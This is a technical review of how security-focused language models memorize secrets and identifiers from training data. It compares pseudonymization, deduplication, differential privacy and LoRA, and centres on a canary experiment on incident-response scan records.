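A plain hash of an IP address offers almost no protection, because one graphics card can hash every IPv4 address in seconds, and an attacker could then look up each pseudonym in a table of the results. With HMAC, the attacker would also need the key to build the table. Organisations that pool their reports under one shared key must trust every member that holds it, since any of them could build the table.

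Shortening the result risks giving two addresses the same pseudonym. With eight hexadecimal characters, there is about a 1% chance that this happens at least once among 10,000 distinct addresses. Among 100,000, the expected number of such pairs is about one.

The model can memorize a pseudonym as easily as an address, but a leaked pseudonym doesn't reveal the address unless the key leaks too. The surrounding text may still identify the victim, for example by describing the only hospital in a named town. Pseudonyms also hide that 198.51.100.21 and 198.51.100.22 are neighbours, which analysts often want to know. And a model that has learned only pseudonyms can't give a defender the address to block unless a separate system with access to the key translates its answer. Keyed pseudonyms therefore suit victims' machines, where the pattern matters more than the name, as in the scan records Kapelinski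 and Kreutz used to test them. Passwords are better deleted, because replacing them with pseudonyms has no benefit.

### What the builders of security models say

| Model | Deduplication | Stated treatment of personal data and secrets |
|---|---|---|
| DarkBERT (2023) | MinHash on whole pages | Masks several kinds of address and all long strings |
| Foundation-Sec-8B (2025) | Bloom filter on paragraphs | "Best practices" for removing personal data |
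| PRIMUS (2025) | MinHash on documents | None in the listed preprocessing steps |
| SecureBERT 2.0 (2025) | MinHash and a comparison of characters | None in the listed preprocessing steps |
| RedSage (2026) | MinHash on web text | Earlier removal of personal data by FineWeb, for web text |

Kassianik and colleagues reduced 4 tebibytes of raw web data to about 25 gibibytes of text. Their process diagram includes a step for replacing personal data, but they describe the step without naming a tool or giving the number of strings replaced. The step covers only personal data, which doesn't usually include a company's API key or an attacker's server password.

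The sources for PRIMUS include underground forums and honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract attackers and record what they do. Honeypot logs often contain the usernames and passwords that attackers tried. Yu and colleagues list filters for quality, duplicates and irrelevant text, but no search for credentials. They also chose not to apply a common web filter that drops any page with a curly bracket, which kept more code and configuration files, where keys often appear. The expert-written reports in the collection, though, average only 83 tokens, which leaves little room for raw data.

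*RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) relies on FineWeb to have removed personal data from its web text. A filter for personal data wouldn't normally look for API keys, and Leon's scan found thousands of working keys in Common Crawl, the source of FineWeb. Suryanto and colleagues also collected 28,637 documents, such as penetration-testing write-ups and manuals, and about 459,000 more from security websites. They don't mention removing personal data or secrets from these documents. Many such write-ups describe attacks on practice machines, whose passwords are harmless, but a scanner could not tell those passwords from real ones.

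These teams may have cleaned their data more carefully than they describe. But outsiders can't tell which strings a cleaning step targeted or how many it missed, so an organisation choosing one of these models can't judge the risk from its documentation. Aghaei and colleagues are unusual in naming memorization as a reason for deduplicating. Yu and colleagues cite better test results, and Jin and colleagues cite savings in time and computing power.

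### When cleaning moves the risk

Cleaning the training data doesn't always make a model leak less. In *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025) compared two versions of OLMo, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and of Dolma, its training data. The newer data took its code from a collection with more near-copies removed and with personal data and keys filtered out. Code snippets with email addresses fell by 91% and those with secret keys by 65%, but those with phone numbers rose by 69%, probably because the filter had no rule for them.

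Rabin and colleagues first gave the models ordinary programming tasks. The share of tasks in which at least one of ten attempts revealed sensitive training data fell from 0.54% to 0.1%. They then imitated an attacker by hiding the sensitive strings in training snippets and asking the models to restore them, and the share rose by 29%, to 2.41%.

With the most effective type of prompt, the older model restored 19 secret keys in about 2,000 cases, and the newer one restored 21 in about 600. The filter cut the number of keys in the training data by two-thirds but hardly changed the number that an attacker could recover. It may have removed mostly keys that the model would not have memorized anyway and left example keys that programmers copy into many projects. The evidence is thin, because there were a few dozen successes at most and the two models differ in more than the filter.

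Removing the most exposed records can also leave others more exposed than expected. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 image classifiers on random halves of a set of 50,000 images to find the 5,000 most vulnerable to membership inference. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the attack identified 1.5% of the training images. Removing the 5,000 should have cut this to 0.1% if the other 45,000 had stayed as safe as before, but after retraining it was 0.6%. The likely reason is that the exposed images are outliers, and once the most unusual ones are gone, the next most unusual stand out.

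Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found the same pattern in a language model. They inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They then prompted it with 25,000 short snippets of web text and noted which addresses appeared. When they removed those addresses and retrained from the original model, new ones appeared. After four rounds of removal and retraining, the same prompts produced none. Retraining without removing anything revealed fewer new addresses, so chance alone doesn't explain the result.

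The addresses that appeared in later rounds were already among the more probable ones in the first model. A developer who tests a model, deletes the passwords it reveals and trains again should therefore expect the new model to reveal others. Removing every known secret with a high exposure score would be safer, and removing every credential would be safer still.

Adding data can raise the extraction risk for records already in the training set. When Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of email addresses, the number extracted rose from 57 to 283. Addresses from the original tenth of the data became up to about 7.5 times as likely to appear once the other nine-tenths were added.

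Similar strings seem to reinforce one another. In a separate experiment, the researchers found 177 addresses that the model revealed only after later training on other text. When they removed later passages containing the same names and retrained, the model revealed only 10 of them. Company email addresses and machine names usually follow a fixed pattern, so incident data from one organisation contains many similar strings. If a scrubber misses some of them and a later batch of reports adds more, the new strings could make the model reveal the ones it missed, including some that an earlier test had failed to extract.

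## What does differential privacy protect, and what does it leave exposed?

Cleaning protects only the strings that the cleaning software finds. Differential privacy doesn't depend on finding them, because it limits how much any one record can change the trained model, whatever the record contains. It was the only remedy that stopped Carlini and colleagues' small network from completing a social security number. But the limit applies to one record at a time, and threat intelligence repeats the same addresses and passwords in many records.

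### The definition

Training a model involves random choices, so the same dataset can produce many different models. Training is differentially private if removing any one record from the dataset barely changes how likely each possible result is.

Formally, a training algorithm *A* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

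Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The set *S* could contain every model that outputs a particular password when prompted. Suppose training without the record would produce such a model once in a million runs. With ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001, adding the record can raise that to at most about 17 in a million runs, which is the sum of e² × 1, or about 7.4, and 10 from δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stricter limit. The other parameter, δ (delta), is an allowance for rare failures, and it has to be very small. A program that published each record in full with a probability of 0.00001 would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.00001, even at ε = 0. From a corpus of a million records, it would publish about ten. For this reason, researchers usually choose a δ no larger than one divided by the number of records.

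The same inequality limits membership inference. At ε = 2, an attacker who accepts a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can correctly identify at most about 0.74% of the true members. Pasquini and colleagues note that this kind of limit holds however much the attacker knows about the other records. Querying the model more often doesn't raise the limit either. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that the guarantee applies to the finished weights, so it covers any later use of them.

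### How DP-SGD trains a model

DP-SGD is the usual algorithm for differentially private training. Kapelinski and Kreutz, among others, have tried it on security data.

1. The software draws a batch, including each record independently with the same small probability.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the adjustment that would improve the model's prediction of that record.
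3. It clips each gradient *g* to a maximum length *C*, using the formula clip(*g*) = *g* · min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖). A longer gradient shrinks to length *C*, and a shorter one stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, divides by the batch size *B*, and adds random noise to every number. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ*C*/*B*.
5. It adjusts the weights using this noisy average.

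An accounting program then adds up the privacy loss over all the steps. It takes the noise multiplier σ, the sampling probability and the number of steps, and returns the total ε for a chosen δ. Developers usually choose ε first and use the program to find the σ that achieves it.

Clipping is necessary because no fixed amount of noise could hide a record with unlimited influence. If the clipping threshold *C* is 1 and a line of random characters produces a gradient of length 12, clipping cuts the line's influence to a twelfth, while an ordinary sentence with a gradient of length 0.8 is unchanged. Random sampling also helps, because an attacker can't know which training steps used a given record.

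Differentially private training takes more memory and time because it computes a separate gradient for each record, while ordinary training needs only the average gradient for the batch. Larger batches reduce the effect of the added noise but require more computation.

### One secret in ten records

The definition of differential privacy doesn't fix the privacy unit, which is whatever the two datasets may differ by, such as one email or all the emails from one person. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used the Enron emails, where the median sender wrote 2 emails and the busiest wrote 5,049. A guarantee for each email protects the median sender far better than the busiest one.

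Differential privacy for individual records protects a secret less well when the secret appears in several of them. If a company trains a model with ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001 for each record, and one password appears in ten records, the training would have to hide all ten at once to hide the password.

The definition can be applied repeatedly to find out what protection remains. Removing one copy can change a probability by a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Removing a second copy does the same again, and the first factor also enlarges the second δ. For *k* copies, the total is

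ε(*k*) = *k*ε and δ(*k*) = δ · (e^(*k*ε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

| Records containing the password | ε | δ | Largest possible increase in a probability, before adding δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00001 | 7.4 times |
| 2 | 4 | 0.00008 | 55 times |
| 3 | 6 | 0.0006 | 403 times |
| 5 | 10 | 0.03 | 22,000 times |
| 7 | 14 | 1.9 | No limit |
| 10 | 20 | 759 | No limit |

A δ above 1 rules nothing out, because no probability can exceed 1. The calculation therefore gives no guarantee for a password that appears in seven or more records. Repeating the password ten times within one record makes no difference, because clipping limits the influence of the whole record.

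This conversion works for any differentially private algorithm and does not account for how DP-SGD works. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) gives an exact calculation for DP-SGD. In the paper's tests, ε grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies while δ stayed fixed. The standard software, which used the general conversion, returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more at one common setting. In the password example, an exact calculation would probably give an ε of 20 or somewhat more, with δ still at 0.00001.

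Whether this guarantee is useful depends on how hard the secret is to guess. An ε of 20 allows a probability to rise by a factor of 485 million, so an attacker who had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a password beforehand could become certain of it. But a Google API key has 210 bits of uncertainty, and a factor of 485 million removes only 29 of them. The attacker's chance of recovering the key from the model would still be at most about δ, or one in 100,000, if the key appeared only in those ten records. Weak differential privacy can therefore protect random keys even when it does not protect passwords that people made up.

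### Choosing a unit for a shared corpus

When several organisations pool their threat intelligence, they could choose any of four privacy units.

| Unit | What the guarantee covers | How to implement it | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | One scan record or one chunk of a report | Ordinary DP-SGD | A string that recurs in other records or in later chunks of the same report |
| Document | One whole report | Average the gradients of a report's chunks, then clip the average | An address that appears in several reports |
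| Indicator | Every passage containing a given string | List the strings, link them to passages and cap the passages per string | Any string missing from the list |
| Contributor | Everything one organisation sent | Average the gradients of a contributor's texts, then clip the average | Facts that several contributors reported |

Document-level privacy is a modest improvement on ordinary DP-SGD, since most corpora already record which report each chunk came from. Chua and colleagues similarly treated all the text about one book as a single unit in their work with book summaries.

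Contributor-level privacy needs many contributors, although it seems a natural choice for a sharing group and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that the methods for individual users also work for organisations. If 20 organisations all took part in each of 300 training steps, ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001 would require noise about 34 times as large as the maximum contribution any one of them could make to a model update. Even if all 20 contributions pointed in the same direction, the noise in any single step would be larger than their sum.

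Differential privacy also worsens predictions considerably when there are thousands of contributors. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on the Enron emails, treating each sender as the unit of privacy and using up to ten emails per sender. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better, was 19.5 without differential privacy, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. On the book summaries, perplexity rose much less, from 25.6 to 27.3 at ε = 1.

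Contributor-level privacy can also leave the subject of a report exposed, and adding more contributors would not fix this. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* that differential privacy hides who supplied a text but not whom the text is about. If five members of a sharing group each report that the same hospital has been breached, the guarantee covers each member's report separately, and the model may still learn about the breach.

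To protect an indicator, the privacy guarantee must cover every passage that contains it, and a typical report contains many indicators. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for emails, each of which may hold private information about its sender and all its recipients. Its algorithm selects a set of emails in which nobody appears more than a fixed number of times, and the privacy accounting then covers groups of that size. Limiting each address to two passages, for example, would give it at least the protection in the table's two-copy row.

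The selection favours emails that involve few people. In a threat corpus, it would tend to drop long reports that list many indicators. The guarantee also covers only the content of the emails and treats the list of who is linked to which email as public. An equivalent guarantee for threat reports would not protect the fact that a report concerns a particular company, which the company might want to hide more than any address.

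Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, apply a related idea to business secrets. Each secret can have its own level of protection, and training samples passages containing common secrets less often. In their test, this needed about an eighth as much noise as DP-SGD on the whole dataset, and test loss was about 7.5% lower. They assume that the organisation already has a list of its secrets and the passages that contain them, and they think compiling that list is perhaps the hardest part.

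An organisation that had such a list of passwords could delete them, which is easier and more reliable for any string that a scrubber can find. The method makes more sense for secrets that run through whole passages, such as an account of how an intruder moved through one company's network.

### What leaked in the early experiments

Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on European human rights cases, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers. They had each model generate about four million tokens and counted how many personal details from its training set appeared in the output, excluding any that a public model also produced.

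Differential privacy at ε = 8 reduced the share of personal details that the largest model in this test output from 23% to 3% for the court cases, from 7.2% to 2.3% for the emails, and from 13.6% to 6.5% for the reviews. Details that appeared more often leaked more often, and long strings did not leak from the models trained with differential privacy.

Some of the remaining 3% may be guesses, since that figure was about the same for all three model sizes and larger models usually memorize more. A model that has learned to write about European court cases will also produce more European names than the public model did, so removing the public model's output would not remove every lucky guess.

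Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Combing for Credentials*, studied software that suggests replies to messages. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 100,000 message-reply pairs from Reddit, where they had planted 100 passwords from a public list of the 10,000 most common, each in ten different replies. Their simulated attacker could also add five pairs to the training data to make the model more likely to list passwords. With 20 queries, the attacker recovered 37 of the 100 passwords from the ordinary model.

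After differentially private training with ε = 1 and δ = 0.000005, the attacks recovered nothing except a single password in each of two cases, possibly by chance. Perplexity on unseen messages rose from 48.3 to 59.1. For ten copies of a password, the general conversion gives ε = 10 and δ = 0.06, which would formally allow an attacker to pick the right password from a list of 10,000 every time. Measured leakage was far below that limit, though a better attack might come closer.

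To find out where the protection fails, the researchers then raised ε to 100, the attacker's pairs to 100 and the copies of each password to as many as 1,000. With 1,000 copies, one query recovered 8 passwords and 20 queries recovered 27. Repetition alone did not cause this failure, because the researchers had also made the privacy setting much weaker and the attacker stronger. The planted copies also totaled 100,000, as many as the message pairs in the original training set.

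Even then, the attacks recovered no complete logins and none of the passphrases made of three random words. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that clipping may explain this, because it limits the influence of unusual records. The result also fits the calculation for random keys, since a hard-to-guess string keeps some protection after a common password has lost it.

### What private pretraining cost

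In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Repeated sequences count as separate units, and the sampling could include one document up to seven times. For seven copies of a document that fits in one sequence, the general group-privacy conversion gives ε = 14 and δ of about 0.00002. Because the per-sequence δ is so small, the converted δ stays below 1 for up to 12 copies.

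Sinha and colleagues compared the model with Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size, and with a GPT-2 model from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
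| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

"VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model" concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. Shortening the sequences made batches of that size feasible.

VaultGemma showed no detectable memorization in a test on about a million training passages, while every non-private Gemma model showed some. But passages sampled evenly across a corpus mostly appear only once or a few times, and the differential privacy guarantee is strongest for such passages. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) instead tested 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, the public dataset behind the Pythia models.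 Given the first 50 tokens of each passage, VaultGemma completed the next 50 exactly for 7.6% of them, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger non-private model.

Google has not published VaultGemma's training data, so Diwan and colleagues could not check whether or how often these passages appeared in it. Some may be standard texts with thousands of copies, which a private model can legitimately learn. However, VaultGemma also completed a SHA-1 file hash from its first half, which is hard to explain as a guess because the second half has 80 bits of uncertainty. This does not violate the guarantee, which gives little protection to a hash that occurs in enough sequences.

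VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee covers only its pretraining run. The model's download page, Google's *vaultgemma 1b*, gives the ε and δ for that process. If a security company then fine-tunes VaultGemma on incident reports without differential privacy, the model can memorize them as any other model would. The guarantee still holds for the pretraining data, except for text that also appears in the incident reports.

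Private fine-tuning protects the fine-tuning data but not whatever the model memorized in pretraining, and Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. Still, fine-tuning is the stage that matters for a company worried about its own clients' data. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a separate procedure for this stage, using the Gemma models as the example.

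### Why noise suits keys and not indicators

VaultGemma's settings help explain which strings a model can learn despite the noise. A phrase that occurs in one sequence in a thousand is in about 518 sequences per batch, so over 100,000 training steps it could push the weights in a similar direction about 52 million times. Random noise partly cancels out, so over the same steps it adds up to only about 194 times the largest push from one sequence. A key in a single sequence that is drawn five times pushes the weights only five times, which is far too few to stand out from the noise.

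With 16 copies, which was enough for near-perfect inference in Wei and colleagues' non-private models, the key would get about 80 pushes. This picture is rough because the useful direction changes as the model learns, but it is consistent with experiments.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 or below, the model did not learn even the facts that appeared 900 times. The experiment used only five facts at each level of repetition and a tiny training set, so the exact thresholds will not carry over to a large corpus.

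They found a milder effect in a more realistic test. They fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining data ended. The model then wrote its own articles, and software checked each claim against the original. For articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after fine-tuning without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful about those subjects. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what the model already knew from pretraining.

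Losing rare details in private training is welcome for credentials, because nobody needs the model to know them, but it defeats the purpose of training on indicators. Most file hashes and server addresses appear in only a few reports, and the model can't work them out from general patterns. Private training can still teach general patterns, such as how reports describe attacks or how people choose passwords. Pasquini and colleagues' password model stayed useful at ε below 1 because the private step had to capture the habits of a whole group of users rather than any one person's details.

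A model that has not learned an IP address may still invent one. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more candidate tokens, and that their private models made more false claims instead of leaving the facts out. A security model trained this way would probably generate a correctly formatted IP address where a report calls for one, but the address itself would be made up.

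How much DP-SGD protects a string depends on how often the string appears, not on how sensitive it is. Deduplicating the data first helps, but a per-record guarantee would still give almost no protection to a key that remained on thousands of different web pages. Meanwhile, the model would probably fail to learn the address of a new attack server that only one company had reported.

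## Which defences held up on incident-response data?

Kapelinski and Kreutz appear to be the only researchers to have tested pseudonymization and differential privacy on the same planted secrets in incident-response data. Pseudonymization kept the original identifiers out of the models. Training with larger batches, and so updating the weights fewer times, removed most of the measurable memorization. Differential privacy did not significantly reduce it further, but little remained by then.

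### The experiment

The training data came from their synthetic replica of the 70,951 Brazilian scan records, which copied the statistical patterns of the real records but used invented identifiers and public vulnerabilities that did not appear in the originals. A classifier could tell real records from synthetic ones almost perfectly, which they attribute to differences in the length of the text descriptions.

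The experiment used 3,000 records, 750 from each of four severity levels, with 20 canaries added (invented IP addresses, hardware addresses, machine names and asset names). Each canary appeared in ten records, and training made three passes over the data, so each model was trained on every canary 30 times.

The four models were Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters), VaultGemma (1 billion), Qwen3 (1.7 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). Kapelinski and Kreutz used graphics cards with 12 to 16 GB of memory, which a response team could plausibly own. Every run used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In their attack scenario, a response team gives its adapter to the organisations it serves, and one of them tests candidate strings by reading the probabilities the model assigns to them.

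They compared four ways of training:

1. Raw training used 4 records per update, which makes about 2,400 updates in three passes.
2. Large-batch training used 32 records per update, which makes about 300, and compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each (quantization) to save memory.
3. Private training at ε = 8 added DP-SGD to the large-batch set-up.
4. Private training at ε = 2 did the same with a stricter limit.

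Both private versions had δ = 0.00001. The experiment produced 96 adapters, one for each combination of four models, four training methods, original or pseudonymized records, and three random seeds.

### How much memorization remained

The table gives the average exposure of the canaries in bits, measured against 100 similar strings. The maximum possible is 6.66. The models in the last column had raw training on pseudonymized records, so they never saw the original canaries.

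| Model | Raw | Large batches | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 2 | Never saw the canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.49 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 1.50 | 1.31 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.48 | 2.83 | 2.60 | 2.51 | 2.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.98 | 3.20 | 2.68 | 2.92 | 2.16 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 3.60 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.40 |

After raw training, the typical canary ranked about 3rd of 101 strings in Llama and about 9th in Gemma. Large-batch training lowered exposure by 36% to 66%. The two private versions did not differ significantly from large-batch training or from each other.

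VaultGemma's private pretraining did not help. After training on the raw data, it had memorized the canaries about as well as Gemma 3. This was expected because its privacy guarantee covers only the pretraining data.

A model that had memorized none of the canaries would average about 1.4 bits, not the 1 bit that Kapelinski and Kreutz use as the chance level. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.44, the value for a very large pool. With only twenty canaries, the average from a single run would fall between 0.8 and 2.0 bits about 95% of the time. The scores for Gemma and VaultGemma after large-batch or private training are therefore consistent with chance.

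Qwen3 scored 2.60 bits on canaries it had never seen, so its scores of 2.5 to 2.8 bits are not good evidence of leftover memorization. The model must have assigned those strings a higher probability than their rivals without having been trained on them. Both example canaries in the paper end in 42, a number that people choose unusually often, and a language model may also give it a higher probability. Drawing each canary at random from the same pool as its 100 rivals would have avoided this problem.

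The models that never saw the canaries are a better baseline than theoretical chance. Compared with them, raw training raised Qwen3's score by 1.9 bits, and large batches reduced that increase to 0.2. In Llama, large batches reduced the increase from 2.8 bits to 1.0. Llama is therefore the only one of the four models that shows clear signs of memorization after large-batch training. These differences are approximate because the paper averages the last column slightly differently, which can shift a score by about 0.1 bits.

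After training on raw data, Qwen3 scored canaries that looked like real Brazilian machine names and internal addresses at 4.88 bits, compared with 3.85 bits for canaries from address ranges reserved for documentation. Kapelinski and Kreutz conclude that realistic identifiers are more vulnerable. Some of the gap may again reflect a preference the model had before training.

The study did not test whether a model would output a canary unprompted, because all four of its attacks score strings that the attacker has already chosen.

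### Why fewer updates helped

To find out why large batches worked, Kapelinski and Kreutz repeated raw training but stopped after about 300 updates. This reproduced 66% of the fall in exposure in VaultGemma, 89% in Gemma, 114% in Qwen3 and 132% in Llama, averaging 100%. They conclude that the number of updates explains most of the effect, and that earlier comparisons of raw and private training may have credited differential privacy with a reduction that came from fewer updates.

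Stopping early also cut the number of times the model saw each canary from 30 to about 4, because 300 updates at 4 records each cover only 1,200 records. This experiment alone can't separate the effect of fewer updates from the effect of fewer exposures.

Another run, with batches of 32 and no quantization, is better evidence because it kept all three passes, so the model still saw each canary 30 times. Exposure fell by 2.00 bits in Gemma, 1.79 in Llama and 1.53 in Qwen3, nearly the whole effect. VaultGemma was the exception, with a drop of only 0.96 bits from larger batches and 1.41 from quantization alone.

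A rough calculation explains why the early stop and the large batches had similar effects. An update uses the average gradient of its batch, so a canary in a batch of 4 gets a quarter of the influence, and one in a batch of 32 gets a thirty-second. Adding up the sightings gives each canary's total influence:

- raw training: 30 sightings × 1/4 = 7.5
- raw training stopped early: 3.75 sightings × 1/4 = 0.94
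- large batches: 30 sightings × 1/32 = 0.94

Both changes cut the total by a factor of eight. The optimizer rescales each update, so the figures are only a guide, but memorization appears to depend on the number of updates, the size of each update and the canary's share of the data.

The size of each update depends on the learning rate, which Kapelinski and Kreutz kept the same throughout. Developers often raise it when they use larger batches, and this could bring much of the memorization back.

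In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails and Llama 2 on profiles of invented authors, using many combinations of batch size, learning rate and number of updates. They adjusted the noise so that every combination they compared had the same ε, and kept only models that had learned the task well.

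At ε = 8, one Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters could name the genre of more than 80% of the invented authors, while others trained with different settings could do so for almost none. More updates and higher learning rates increased memorization, and the learning rate had the larger effect. For the same total number of records processed, larger batches with fewer updates led to less memorization.

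The order of the data also matters. Schwarzschild and colleagues put eight copies of each canary early, in the middle or late in the fine-tuning of a 20-billion-parameter model. With a constant learning rate, median exposure rose from 3.68 bits for early canaries to the maximum of 13.29 for late ones. With a rate that fell towards zero, it dropped from 8.76 to 1.32, because the last updates were too small to teach the model much. They recommend that auditors report the number of updates and the learning-rate schedule. Kapelinski and Kreutz also used a falling rate, so records near the end of their runs probably had less effect on the model.

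### Does LoRA prevent memorization?

LoRA is cheap because it trains few numbers. It leaves a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W′* = *W* + α*BA*

*B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, *r* is the rank, and α is a scaling factor. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, ordinary fine-tuning changes about 4.2 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 16 trains 65,536, or 1.6% as many. Training so few numbers should leave the model less room to store individual records.

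Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found that LoRA nearly eliminated copying. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers for ten passes, generated 1,000 texts from each model and checked them with a plagiarism detector. After full fine-tuning with 20 copies of each paper, the detector found paraphrased training text in more than half of the output. With LoRA it found almost none, whatever the model's size or the number of copies. Fewer than five of the texts generated by Llama 3.1 8B closely resembled a training text.

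The test would miss most leaked credentials because the models generated text from an empty prompt. It would detect a memorized password only if a model happened to produce it. But an attacker who has part of a report can prompt the model with that part and ask for the rest.

In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) mixed real medical records into the training data, gave the models the beginnings of those records and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. LoRA reduced memorization by up to a factor of ten compared with full fine-tuning, in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with little loss of accuracy. But memorization under LoRA still increased with model size and with repeated records, which contradicts Wang and Li's findings. Bossy and colleagues suggest that Wang and Li's GPT-2 models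 were too small to show these effects.

The protection also depends on the rank. These are their results for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, one of the models in the Brazilian study:

| Rank | Completed exactly, records without copies | Completed exactly, records with ten copies | Accuracy on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.31% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.31% | 21% | 51.1% |
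| 128 | 0.42% | 37% | 51.0% |
| 256 | 0.57% | 49% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.63% | 50% | 53.0% |

Kapelinski and Kreutz used rank 16 and ten copies. At that setting, Bossy and colleagues' model completed only about one repeated record in 300, yet raw training left Llama's canaries near the top of their ranking. The two results are compatible because a model can prefer the right address to its neighbours even if it cannot reproduce a 50-token passage. An IP address is much shorter than 50 tokens, so a low completion rate on long passages is weak evidence that a model won't reveal one.

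Other experiments also found memorization with LoRA. In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), a model fine-tuned with LoRA for 20 passes on names paired with ID numbers revealed them about as readily as one fine-tuned without LoRA. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on text similar to its pretraining data, a strong membership inference attack distinguished training records from other records almost perfectly, with or without LoRA.

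### Was differential privacy unnecessary?

The Brazilian results don't show that differential privacy is ineffective, because Kapelinski and Kreutz added it only to large-batch training, where most of the memorization had already gone. They report that the private training software does not work with quantized models and LoRA at batches smaller than 32. They did not test private training with as many updates as raw training.

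Differential privacy reduces memorization more visibly when there is more of it to remove. Shi et al. (2025), in *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs*, planted a sentence containing a six-digit ID number ten times in the training data. After ordinary training, the number's exposure was close to the roughly 19.9 bits at which an attacker could extract it. Their version of differentially private training, which gives sensitive tokens more protection, sharply reduced exposure even when they applied it after the model had memorized the number.

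In Marek and colleagues' LoRA experiment, the membership attack's success fell from about 1.00 without differential privacy to 0.71 at ε = 8 and 0.52 at ε = 0.1, where 0.5 is random guessing. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) found no measurable memorization in a 410-million-parameter model after private fine-tuning with up to eight copies of each canary, even at ε = 16.

The results are less clear for larger models. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, the Munich group also tried differentially private training of Llama models on its hospital letters, again giving the first letter of each name as a hint. Private training at ε = 6 cut the average number of correct names from 46 to 27 with 1 billion parameters and from 57 to 23 with 3 billion, but the number rose from 48 to 50 with 8 billion. The original 8-billion-parameter model, which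 had never seen the letters, completed 83 names, so fine-tuning may not have added any memorization for differential privacy to remove.

Large-batch training also doesn't guarantee protection against attacks stronger than those in the study. Private training does, but the guarantee is weak for these canaries. The general group calculation gives no limit for ten copies at ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001.

### What pseudonymization achieved

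For the pseudonymized runs, Kapelinski and Kreutz replaced each identifier with an eight-character HMAC pseudonym. Models trained on this data exposed the original canaries 40% to 61% less than models trained on the originals. This reduction understates the protection, because the models in the pseudonymized runs never saw the originals. Their remaining 1.3 to 2.6 bits of exposure reflect prior preferences and chance, not memorization.

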